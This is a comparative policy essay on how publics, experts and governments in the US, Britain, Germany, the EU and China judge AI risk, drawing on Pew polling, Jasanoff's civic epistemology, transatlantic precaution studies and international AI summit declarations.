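Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed people in 25 countries about AI in 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 28,333 adults outside the United States, about 1,200 per country on average, collected between 8 January and 26 April. In the United States, Pew asked 3,605 people about regulation in March and 5,023 about their feelings towards AI in June.

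| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 46% | 53% |
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 57% | 70% |
| Trust the EU to do so | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Trust the United States to do so | 44% | 37% | 33% |
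| Trust China to do so | 13% | 24% | 23% |

The figures for worry are weak evidence about civic epistemology, because two people can be equally afraid of AI and disagree about whom to believe. Trust in a regulator is more relevant, since it concerns whose judgement people are willing to accept. The figures for trust fit Jasanoff's contrast between American distrust and British trust fairly well, since Americans were more sceptical than Britons of their own country as a regulator.

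In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. Germans' greater trust does not come only from being less worried, since among people who were mainly concerned, 56 percent of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 47 percent of the British. Pew could not make this comparison for Americans because it asked different samples about worry and regulation.

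France and Japan fit this pattern less well. Only 47 percent of the French and 41 percent of the Japanese trusted their own country to regulate AI, close to the American figure, though neither country is known for settling technical disputes through American-style lawsuits. Low trust could come from an adversarial way of testing claims, but also from a recent scandal or an unpopular government.

Party loyalty affects the answers. Two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and those leaning Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and those leaning Democratic, even though both groups live under the same courts and agencies. In Germany, 43 percent of people who liked the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. This 35-point gap within Germany is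 larger than the 28-point gap between Germans and Americans on the same question.

The results also weaken the case for a shared European civic epistemology. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), trust in the EU to regulate AI ranged from 71 percent in Germany to 38 percent in Greece, although the AI Act applies in both. The median was 54 percent across the nine member states surveyed and only slightly lower, at 48 percent, in the other countries. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect at the time, so experience with the law could still change this pattern.

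Americans' distrust of the government on AI may be rising quickly. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a later Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies. In March 2025, 47 percent had expressed little or no trust in the United States as a regulator. A 20-point rise in about a year would be too fast to reflect a settled way of judging knowledge. The earlier figure concerned "the United States" and the later one "the government", so some of the rise may come from the wording.

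Many people also have no firm opinion to report, because they seldom think about AI as a political problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When people without a firm opinion say whether they trust a country to regulate AI, they may be expressing their general opinion of that country.

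Trippenbach and his co-authors also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. This suggests that at least one structural risk, job loss, matters more to the public than to most officials who write AI safety rules. Some caution is warranted because two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public. The article also combines all five countries in its main survey results, so it can't show whether Germans and Americans differ.

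### Missing answers, especially from China

Pew asked people in other countries about China but did not survey anyone in China. Other pollsters can reach Chinese respondents through online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, often for a small payment. These panels easily miss people who are old, poor or rarely online.

Pew found that in many countries, people who were online less often were more worried about AI. In Greece, for example, 52 percent of them were mainly concerned, compared with 20 percent of those who were online almost constantly. An online sample could therefore make a country look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. Pollsters can give extra weight to the few older or less educated people who respond, but this corrects the bias only if those people think like similar people who are offline.

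Even good samples can be hard to compare when people are surveyed in different ways. Pew telephoned people in Britain and Germany, while most Americans in its randomly recruited panel answer online. Some people are more polite about their government to a live interviewer than on a web form, so part of the gap between Germans and Americans could come from this difference in method.

Political questions cause a further problem in China. People in Britain can tell a survey that they distrust the government without risk, but people in China cannot be sure who will see their answers, so they may give the safe answer or refuse to answer. If critics of the government do either more often than its supporters, the published figure for trust will be too high.

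Researchers can partly correct for respondents hiding sensitive opinions by using a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not trust the government to control AI". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 40 percent of people probably agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has had to admit it. The method needs large samples, and respondents still have to believe that their answers are safe. Without such a check, a high trust figure from China is weak evidence about what people there accept as proof.

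A survey could test Jasanoff's idea more directly by varying the proof that an AI model is unsafe, which neither Pew nor Seismic did. Researchers might tell some respondents that the model had failed a laboratory test, others that a court had found it defective, and others that a commission representing all the affected groups had judged it dangerous. They would then ask whether respondents believed the model was unsafe. If her descriptions hold for AI, the test or the court should persuade Americans most, and the commission should persuade Germans most.

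### Forty experts in three countries

Interviews can show how people reason, which multiple-choice questions can't. For a 2025 study, three communication researchers based in Amsterdam, Bremen and Zurich interviewed 40 people who work on or write about AI in the United States, Germany and China. The researchers recruited them through direct messages, their own contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees. The experts came from industry, government, universities, the media and campaign groups, but the Chinese ones came only from industry and universities. Chinese journalists were willing to advise the researchers but declined to be interviewed, because most Chinese media are state-owned and talking to foreign academics is sensitive.

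The researchers asked who was responsible for AI and what future the interviewees expected, then grouped the answers into sociotechnical imaginaries. German officials, industry associations and campaigners wanted well-regulated innovation that would make Europe less dependent on others. They hoped other countries would copy the rules, as they had copied European privacy law. The American government and American industry hoped to stay ahead of China. American companies also presented themselves as able to police their own technology through ethics departments, although some interviewees thought these departments had little power.

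In China, experts often described AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality, an ageing population and crime. They were less confident about the AI industry, worrying about its dependence on foreign chips and about investors who wanted quick profits. Some dismissed the industry's ethics work as cosmetic.

Two Chinese interviewees commented on what the public accepts as proof. One thought people saw the convenience of AI every day and felt little need to imagine what might happen to their data. Another credited strict laws and crackdowns on internet crime. The first explanation resembles what Jasanoff calls public demonstration, because a technology gains acceptance by working where everyone can see it. But both interviewees were experts guessing at public opinion, as in Zhang's interviews about GM food.

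Experts in all three countries also described AI as a race and feared that their country would fall behind. Companies benefit from this idea because they can use it to ask for money and favourable rules. They also fund much of the university research on AI and, in the United States, many of the campaign groups that criticise them. Corporate influence varied by country, though. American companies promoted the idea of a race alongside the government, while German and Chinese companies adopted visions that their governments had led, and in China the state remained dominant.

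Academics and campaigners in both the United States and Germany also described AI as a tool that people control and objected to talk of AI acting on its own. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission later made the same argument about the agent break-ins. On this question, a researcher in Berlin might have more in common with one in California than either has with an industry lobbyist at home. A theory of national ways of knowing has to allow for such professional loyalties.

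The study cannot show how common any of these views are. The people it quotes are numbered up to 19 for the Americans and only up to 8 for the Chinese. The researchers chose the three countries because their regulatory traditions differ, and expected their experts to differ too, which may have made national contrasts easier to notice. They also asked more about desirable futures than about evidence, and an American and a German who want the same future can still need different proof that a model is safe.

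### An innovation gap, a trust deficit and a stability risk

*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compares the United States, the EU and China using official documents, which are easier to collect than interviews. It covers software that makes or informs decisions for public bodies, such as courts and welfare offices. Few laws deal specifically with such software, so the comparison relies mostly on general AI policy.

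Mark and Morison take their method from the political theorist Carol Bacchi. She works backwards from a policy to the problem it assumes, then looks for what that description leaves out. If a government responds to unemployment with training courses, it assumes that the unemployed lack skills, and it may overlook a shortage of jobs. Mark and Morison use her questions as a guide, without going through them step by step. They chose prominent policy papers, proposals and government statements, mostly from 2020 to early 2025.

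They conclude that American policy treats AI as an "innovation gap", in which regulation is the obstacle. They trace this to Bill Clinton's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Even Joe Biden's administration relied mostly on voluntary guidance. American policymakers tend to assume that existing laws are enough, so they give little attention to harms those laws don't cover and do not clearly recognise a right to have an automated decision explained.

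Mark and Morison describe EU policy as a response to a "trust deficit", the idea that people will not use AI unless the law makes it trustworthy. They connect this to the precautionary principle, which lets officials regulate a danger before the scientific evidence is conclusive. This part of their argument is the most relevant to civic epistemology, because the principle governs how much proof a government needs before it acts. They add that the EU tends to assume that explaining a decision makes someone accountable for it, but an explanation may not help a person who cannot change the outcome.

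The label for China is "stability risk". Officials worry that AI could spread false information, unsettle public opinion or weaken the Party's values. The 2021 data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of some automated decisions and refuse others, a formal right that American policy does not clearly grant. But the law contains broad exemptions for state agencies, and Mark and Morison find that, like the safety framework, it does not address the state's own use of algorithms.

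These labels are useful summaries of what officials emphasise, but less reliable evidence of how a whole country thinks. In Pew's survey, Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI far more than Americans trusted the US to, so by this measure Americans had the larger trust deficit. However, when EU officials talk about trust, they mean trust in the technology more than trust in the regulator, and strict rules may be one reason Germans are confident.

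The labels also depend on which documents Mark and Morison chose and how they read them. Someone who concentrated on the sections about workers and competition in Biden's 2023 order might have concluded that American policy treats AI as a problem of fairness. Mark and Morison could have checked this by removing country names from the documents and asking other readers to sort them by problem, but they do not report such a test.

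### Convergence after 2024?

Mark and Morison also find that all three powers have recently moved towards lighter regulation. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order. It also removed references in its guidance to agencies to his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed law on liability for AI, days after announcing a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. Chinese officials softened their rules on generative AI between the draft and the final text.

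Mark and Morison call this a common trend after 2024, but the Chinese change they describe dates from 2023, and they cite researchers who place the start of China's looser period in 2022. France, Germany and Italy were already trying to weaken the AI Act in 2023. The evidence therefore fits three separate shifts over several years better than one simultaneous shift.

Later events have been mixed as well. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules fits the trend, but two other changes do not: China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, and the European Commission's new powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The US system for examining frontier models before release also moves away from the deregulation of 2025, although it is voluntary.

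American, Chinese and European official language on AI was similar well before 2024. For *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) read 31 documents published between 2015 and 2023, 11 American, 11 Chinese and nine European. They found that all three powers presented AI as a tool for solving national problems and treated its risks as manageable. For example, a Chinese report described AI as a "super assistant" that would make people smarter without replacing them, and a White House document warned that refusing to use AI out of fear could be as problematic as the harm itself.

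Schmid and colleagues discuss some of the same documents as Mark and Morison, including the EU's 2020 White Paper and China's 2017 AI plan, but the two teams emphasise different things in them. Schmid's team looked for ideas about how people and machines should work together, and most governments will sound alike on a question that general. Mark and Morison asked what each government was trying to fix, which is more likely to reveal differences between them.

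The similarities may partly come from the method. Schmid's team chose the three powers partly because their documents were available in English. The team read some Chinese documents in translation, which can hide distinctions such as the two meanings of "loss of control" in Chinese. Two researchers divided the coding and discussed unclear cases, so a second person may not have checked every reading. The report with the "super assistant" came from a university institute, so it is weaker evidence of the government's position.

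American, European and Chinese documents all promise human control over AI, but the governments may still disagree about what counts as proof of it. A European official may accept a manufacturer's paperwork as evidence, while the Chinese safety framework calls for an emergency switch. To find out whether the promise means the same thing in each place, a researcher would have to study how inspectors check for human control as well as what the documents say.

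## What the national cases share, and rival explanations of their differences

The table below covers all five polities. For the United States, Britain and Germany, a note in brackets compares each entry with what we would expect from Jasanoff's earlier comparisons. Her work gives no comparable expectations about AI in the EU or China, so those rows have no notes.

| | Who counts as an expert | What counts as proof | Who answers for harm | Where structural risk appears |
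|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI researchers with strong credentials, on both sides of a dispute (met) | An injury or large loss traced to one company, though California acted before a disaster (partly met) | Companies, in court (met) | Biden's revoked order and objections to bills, but hardly any enforceable duties (partly met) |
| Britain | Former AI company staff and academics in a government institute (contradicted) | The institute's tests, of which the public sees selected results (partly met) | Ministers and officials, before Parliament (met) | Outside the institute's tests, in separate studies and speeches (met) |
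| Germany | People whom the government or the parties pick from affected institutions (met) | A joint report, though one came with 71 dissents (partly met) | Companies, under legal duties that ministers tried to loosen (partly met) | Commission reports, but seldom ministers' demands (partly met) |
| European Union | Officials, standards bodies and independent drafters | Paperwork for most systems, tests for the most capable models | Makers and users of AI, before regulators | The margins of a legal category designed for the most capable models |
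| China | Senior scientists, state institutes and companies | Official standards and assessments, and sometimes lived experience that the press may report | Companies, before regulators | The national safety framework, except where the state itself might cause the harm |

The cases met five of the twelve expectations, partly met six and contradicted one. The contradiction is Britain's choice of experts, few of whom had a long record of public service.

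This score probably overstates how well the theory fits, because "partly met" can include cases with substantial evidence against it. For example, German ministers' opposition to binding rules in 2023 could have justified a rating of "contradicted".

One check is to swap the expectations between countries. Two of them, that officials would put off a general law and that they would do little about jobs and corporate power, fit Britain as well as the United States, so we learn little from them about what is distinctively British or American. The expectations about accountability are more informative because they fit badly when swapped. Americans have fought over responsibility for AI mainly through lawsuits, and the British mainly through parliamentary committees.

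The polities also have a lot in common. American, British, European and Chinese documents all list weapons assistance, cyberattacks and some form of lost control over AI as risks. California and the EU both use computing thresholds. American, British and European officials learn much of what they know about the models from the companies that make them. In every polity, structural risk appears more often in reports than in enforceable duties, although China has imposed a few such duties. A theory of national differences does little to explain these similarities. The same companies, overlapping groups of experts and copying between polities explain them better.

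### Four rival explanations

Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, tested five possible reasons why the two regulate some risks differently: political systems, legal systems, public perceptions of risk, trade protectionism, and each government's sensible response to the merits of the case. None fully explained the differences. The AI cases also seem to need more than one explanation.

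Governments may simply be protecting their own AI companies. If so, we would expect weak rules where the leading developers are based, stricter rules elsewhere, and a shift toward weaker rules when a promising company appears at home. Germany in November 2023 best distinguishes this explanation from a cultural one. Ministers with hopes for Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules, though a cultural preference for settling matters by law should have led them to support such rules.

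But the location of companies can't explain why California regulated AI companies even though, by Governor Newsom's count, most of the leading ones are based there. Companies also don't always get what they ask for. Millstone writes in Issues in Science and Technology that biotechnology companies asked for a review of the EU's 1990 directive on releasing GM organisms because they expected looser rules. The directive that replaced it eleven years later was much stricter.

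Britain and the EU, which both depend on foreign developers, are harder to interpret. Culture might explain why only the EU has passed binding rules, but so might the size of the European market, since losing it would cost a developer much more than losing the British one.

If the governing party decides AI policy, policy should change when a new party takes office and stay much the same otherwise. The United States fits this prediction. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, when American courts, companies and habits of judging evidence had not changed. In Britain, however, Labour campaigned on binding rules and replaced the Conservatives in 2024, then kept the institute and its voluntary arrangements. In Germany, different coalitions asked for lighter rules in 2023 and 2025. The governing party seems to matter most where one person can reverse a policy alone.

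Rivalry between states should make governments resist rules that would slow their own developers and treat foreign models as a danger. This prediction fits the American AI Action Plan and the Chinese security minister's warning about Anthropic's Mythos.

Rivalry is less helpful for explaining how countries respond to emotional dependence on chatbots. The United States and China compete with each other and both have large AI industries, so they face similar pressure. Yet Chinese regulators wrote rules for human-like AI services, while American families sued after someone had died. Culture could explain the American response, since Jasanoff would expect private parties to prove harm against a company in court. The Chinese response may have more to do with the powers of the country's internet regulator than with what its citizens accept as proof.

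A country's formal institutions are the strongest rival explanation to culture. On this account, the form of a policy depends on who has the legal power to do what. Bills stall easily in Congress, so presidents issue orders, states pass their own laws and injured people go to court. The European Commission has a small budget but can propose binding law, so it regulates. German governments usually need the support of several parties, so they set up broad committees.

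This explanation accounts for most of the table without appealing to culture. It is also hard to separate from Jasanoff's theory, which holds that civic epistemologies take shape within a state's own decision-making processes, so an American lawsuit is evidence for both.

Britain is the best case for telling the rival explanations apart. A government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass a law fairly easily, and Labour had promised one, so formal institutions don't explain why no bill had reached Parliament more than two years later. A British preference for leaving matters to trusted experts would explain the delay, but so would fear of losing early access to American models.

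Australia complicates the comparison because it shares much of Britain's parliamentary tradition but promised a regulator soon after the Medicare break-in. That promise better fits Wiener and Rogers' idea that governments respond to the merits of the case.

### Reversals within one country

Rapid policy reversals are the hardest cases for a cultural explanation, because a stable culture cannot by itself explain a change in policy. The clearest example is the US government's shift from mandatory reporting to deregulation and then to voluntary checks.

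A defender of the theory could reply that culture affects how a government acts rather than which direction it takes. Biden and Trump did rely on similar instruments, but they also governed under the same constitution, so formal institutions explain this continuity as easily as culture does.

Another possible reply is that a crisis can change institutions without changing the underlying culture. Jasanoff says this about Britain after BSE, where she thinks the reforms left core beliefs about how to preserve trust unchanged. She may be right, but to check, a researcher would need evidence of those beliefs from sources other than the inquiry and reforms, such as surveys from before and after the crisis.

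### Did America and Europe change places?

A slower reversal is just as hard to reconcile with the common idea that Americans take risks and Europeans avoid them. Vogel (2012), in *The Politics of Precaution*, argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that the opposite has been true since about 1990. The United States used to be stricter on pesticides, car exhaust, ozone-depleting chemicals and new drugs. Europe later became stricter on beef hormones, GM crops, industrial chemicals and hazardous materials in electronics.

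In *The Politics of Precaution*, a summary written for the research network ARCS, Vogel gives three causes, including public pressure and party politics. Public pressure grew in Europe, while Americans became more satisfied with existing rules. Republican presidents such as Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush had expanded environmental regulation, but from the 1990s conservative Republicans made new federal rules much harder to adopt. In Europe, influential politicians on the right continued to support strict standards.

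The remaining cause is what officials must show before they can act. American procedures increasingly guarded against restricting something harmless (a false positive). After several policy failures, European officials worried more about approving something harmful (a false negative).

This last cause is close to civic epistemology, because it concerns how much proof a government needs. If Vogel is right, that standard can change within a generation. He also points out that California and other states adopted rules modelled on European ones while the federal government was deadlocked, so the United States had no single approach even in the later period.

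Vogel chose the risks he studied, and a different selection might have led him to a different conclusion. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) by sampling risks at random. They searched studies of risk published since 1970 and collected 11,992 entries from 403 lists. After removing duplicates, risks from other regions and items too vague to study, they had 2,878 risks, from nuclear power to police work, and drew 100 of them.

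For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk. They scored the year +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. If American rules on a chemical were stricter for ten years and the two sides were equal for the other 25, that chemical's average score would be −10/35, or about −0.29. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and also calculated scores that gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of.

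Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average was −0.02 without this weighting and +0.04 with it. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The individual risks followed many different patterns:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe being stricter | 21 |
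| Shift towards the United States being stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Hammitt and colleagues found that Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The shift was about equivalent to 3 to 6 percent of the risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, with the rest unchanged. Only five of the 100 risks actually made that full switch. The number of ties is somewhat inflated because the researchers scored 12 risks as equal after finding no rules on either side.

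Vogel replied that he was interested in important risks that businesses cause, not in every risk on a list. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) rechecked their sample in response. By their preliminary count, businesses directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, including all five that showed full switches. Counting only the risks that businesses caused therefore raises the share of full switches from 5 percent to only about 6 percent.

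They also doubted that weighting the risks by importance would help Vogel's argument. Tobacco and fine particles in the air are arguably the deadliest risks that either side studied, and American rules on both have been stricter than Europe's since 1990. The two sides even disagree about BSE. Wiener and colleagues think the United States was more cautious than Europe, partly because it restricted blood donations that might carry the human form of the disease.

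*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand, adds about a dozen detailed case studies to these numbers. It finds that the United States and Europe are each cautious about some risks and relaxed about others. For a random sample of risks, this mixed pattern is more convincing than Vogel's claim of a general reversal, though he may still be right about the prominent disputes he describes.

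### What remains of a national pattern

Hammitt and colleagues conclude that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation". Wiener and colleagues agree with Vogel that a fixed national political culture cannot account for the changes they observed. They attribute the pattern mostly to particular crises, institutions and people, and to governments borrowing from each other. The EU, for example, began formally assessing the effects of proposed rules in 2001, long after the United States did.

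These findings are strong evidence against any claim that one country is generally more cautious than another. They are weaker evidence against Jasanoff's view, because the researchers did not design their sample to detect the differences that interest her. If one side banned a practice and the other taxed it, they normally recorded a tie, since they couldn't say which was stricter. They compared written rules without looking at enforcement. They also treated Western Europe as one unit and looked for its most cautious country, so their comparison did not show differences between Britain and Germany.

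Jasanoff's work illustrates that the same regulatory style can accompany different levels of strictness. Hammitt and colleagues cite her 1986 and 1998 publications for the view that an adversarial and legalistic process made the United States more cautious than Europe. In her 2005 comparison of three countries, the United States has the same adversarial process but is the most welcoming to GM crops.

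The two claims are compatible if an adversarial process determines how people argue about a risk but not who wins. An environmental group can sue to block a product, just as a company can sue to block a rule. On this reading, we cannot predict how strict a country's rules will be from its civic epistemology.

### Is the concept too flexible?

Critics can object that civic epistemology seems to treat everyone in a nation as if they reasoned alike, explains decisions only after they have happened, and has trouble accounting for change.

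Disagreement within countries is easy to find in the AI debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, into their premises. On jobs and on human extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help.

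This looks very much like the disagreement about structural risk that a researcher might otherwise attribute to national culture. But it isn't a direct test, because Koçak and colleagues did not compare nationalities, and two people who make opposite forecasts may still accept the same kind of evidence.

Jasanoff allows for variation within nations. Jasanoff and Simmet (2020) write in *No Funeral Bells* that ways of establishing facts for the public differ across social groups and historical periods as well as nations. In her study of disaster inquiries, Jasanoff writes that a civic epistemology is "not a seamless way of knowing".

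Her main American example is Richard Posner, a federal judge who criticised the September 11 commission. Posner thought the single intelligence director it proposed would fail because one system could not handle so much information, secrecy limited how much agencies could safely share, and agencies tended to hoard what they knew. He preferred specific measures such as secure cockpit doors and better baggage screening.

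The example shows that Americans disagree about how much a government can know. It also shows why the theory is hard to disprove. Jasanoff considers the commission's reliance on better analysis and management typically American, but she also calls the suspicion of the state behind Posner's dissent "thoroughly American". The theory would therefore have fitted just as well if the commission had taken Posner's advice, even though his proposal was the opposite of the commission's on the main question.

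Jasanoff also uses this internal variety to explain change. At the start of the same study, she acknowledges that the better scholars become at explaining why societies are stable, the harder it is to explain how they change. She answers that dissenting views within a culture leave openings for new ideas. This is plausible, and it fits the British case, where a few MPs and campaigners kept arguing for binding AI rules while ministers were reluctant. But it does not predict which dissenters will succeed, or when.

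The reply therefore preserves the concept as a description but weakens its predictive power, because if a country contains several ways of knowing, an analyst can usually find one that matches whatever its government did. Jasanoff may not mind, since she has tended to present the concept as an aid to understanding. At the seminar the STEPS Centre reported, she said it helped her see why societies set different priorities and resolve conflicts differently.

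Civic epistemology could still support predictions about national tendencies, such as that Americans will take a larger share of AI disputes to court than the British will. This prediction allows for dissent and exceptions but can still be proved wrong. Predicting how a single dispute will be handled is riskier, because any one dispute may turn out differently. Testing a claim about tendencies would require dozens of disputes in each country, and studies of civic epistemology have usually covered a handful.

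### Form rather than strictness

If culture has a distinct effect on AI policy, it most likely affects the form a policy takes. A reader of Jasanoff's work on biotechnology could have guessed that the agent break-ins of 2026 would lead to lawsuits in the United States and a parliamentary report in Britain, but not whether the companies would pay large fines or nothing.

The form of a policy can determine whether a structural risk gets attention. A lawsuit needs an injured person and a defendant, so even a strict court will seldom deal with falling wages across a region. A commission that includes a trade unionist, like the Bundestag's, has a member with a reason to raise the subject, though ministers may ignore its report.

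Researchers could test the claim about form by adapting Hammitt and colleagues' method. They would draw a random sample of AI disputes and record who complained, what evidence settled the dispute and who was held responsible for the harm, rather than which country was stricter. If these varied as much within countries as between them, the best remaining argument for a cultural explanation would fail.

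Formal institutions, rather than public expectations, could explain even a clear national pattern. The AI Act may help to separate these explanations once its high-risk rules apply across the EU. If people in different member states still demand different evidence about the same software, the wording of the law cannot be the reason, and researchers could look for the cause in national institutions and public expectations.

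## International statements on AI risk, from Bletchley to the US–China dialogue

Governments that regulate AI differently have signed several joint statements about its risks. These statements are useful evidence because officials from very different systems had to agree on one description of the danger. Readers can compare which risks the governments named, whose knowledge they relied on, what they required anyone to do, and whether they mentioned jobs, inequality, concentrated power or racing between developers. Omissions are harder to interpret than inclusions, since a risk may be missing because one government objected to it or because nobody proposed including it.

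### Bletchley: misuse and loss of control

Britain hosted the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. James and Suleiman (2023) report in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China both signed.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on frontier AI. The signatories named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as risks, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, so both accepted that a catastrophe was possible. Bias and privacy appear in a general list of matters to address.

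The Bletchley Declaration barely covers structural risks. It mentions employment only as one of the areas of daily life in which people already use AI. It supports narrowing the digital divide between countries but doesn't mention companies gaining too much power or racing each other.

The governments wanted a shared scientific understanding of the risks and promised to support an international network of researchers. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. None of this was binding, and each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* called the declaration a landmark agreement that recognised a "shared consensus". The governments agreed that frontier AI could be dangerous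 but left open how much proof a government should want before restricting a model.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made firmer commitments. They agreed to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. These commitments were voluntary and covered each company's own models, so they did not apply to wages or market share.

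### Paris: jobs and market concentration

The agenda became much broader at the Paris summit in February 2025, which France and India chaired. In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories stressed the urgent need to reduce inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists their priorities, including "avoiding market concentration" and shaping the future of work positively.

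The Paris statement therefore covered jobs, inequality and concentrated power, though not racing. But the signatories mentioned market concentration in a sentence about helping innovation thrive, treating it as an obstacle to industry. They did not discuss what a very powerful AI company might do to a democracy. They promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, but nothing as specific on market concentration.

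The statement barely mentioned the frontier risks raised at Bletchley. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but singled out the danger to the integrity of information. They also relied on a wider range of knowledge than at Bletchley, welcoming contributions from civil society, companies and researchers and citing the work of bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD.

A note in Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit excludes the danger AI poses to nuclear deterrence, one of the clearest structural risks.

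On 7 February, the Council of the European Union sent its members the text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) "to be adopted" in Paris, so the wording was probably nearly final before the leaders arrived. The United States and Britain refused to sign. HCAMag reports 64 signatories, while Business Standard (2025) reports 58 countries, the EU and the African Union.

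The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

The American government gave no similarly specific explanation, but Vice President JD Vance set out its position in a speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on technology companies and cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

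Vance did discuss two structural risks, job loss and concentrated corporate power. He predicted that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In his account, regulation can cause concentrated power, while the Paris signatories saw preventing it as a task for governments. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because a government could write rules that burden only the largest companies, but they lead officials to look for different evidence.

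Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing. Britain asked for more on security, while Vance objected to regulation as such. Stronger language on security governance might have satisfied Britain but increased American objections.

### New Delhi: wider access to AI

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, states that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its benefits.

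The declaration has seven pillars, which the hosts called *chakras*. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), they include developing people's skills, broadening access to AI, and making systems trustworthy and energy-efficient. Inequality is the main structural concern. The signatories dealt with jobs mostly through training, and with concentrated power by seeking wider access to AI resources. Wider access could help a start-up in Nairobi rent computing power without necessarily weakening the company that supplies it.

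On security, the participants in New Delhi looked largely to technical solutions and voluntary action by industry. They did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophe or mention a race between developers. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that the declaration emphasizes respect for national sovereignty.

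ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) names the United States and Britain among the signatories. Vikaspedia gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations. China also signed. The United States signed without accepting international regulation. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and he could support the declaration because it required so little of his government.

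### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. He worked with more than 100 experts on the second full edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the independent writers had the final say on the text. They reviewed published research on general-purpose AI and made no policy recommendations.

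They divided the risks into three groups. "Malicious use" covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. "Malfunctions" covers unreliable systems and loss of control. "Systemic risks" covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically when they rely on AI. This category is different from the EU's legal category of systemic risk.

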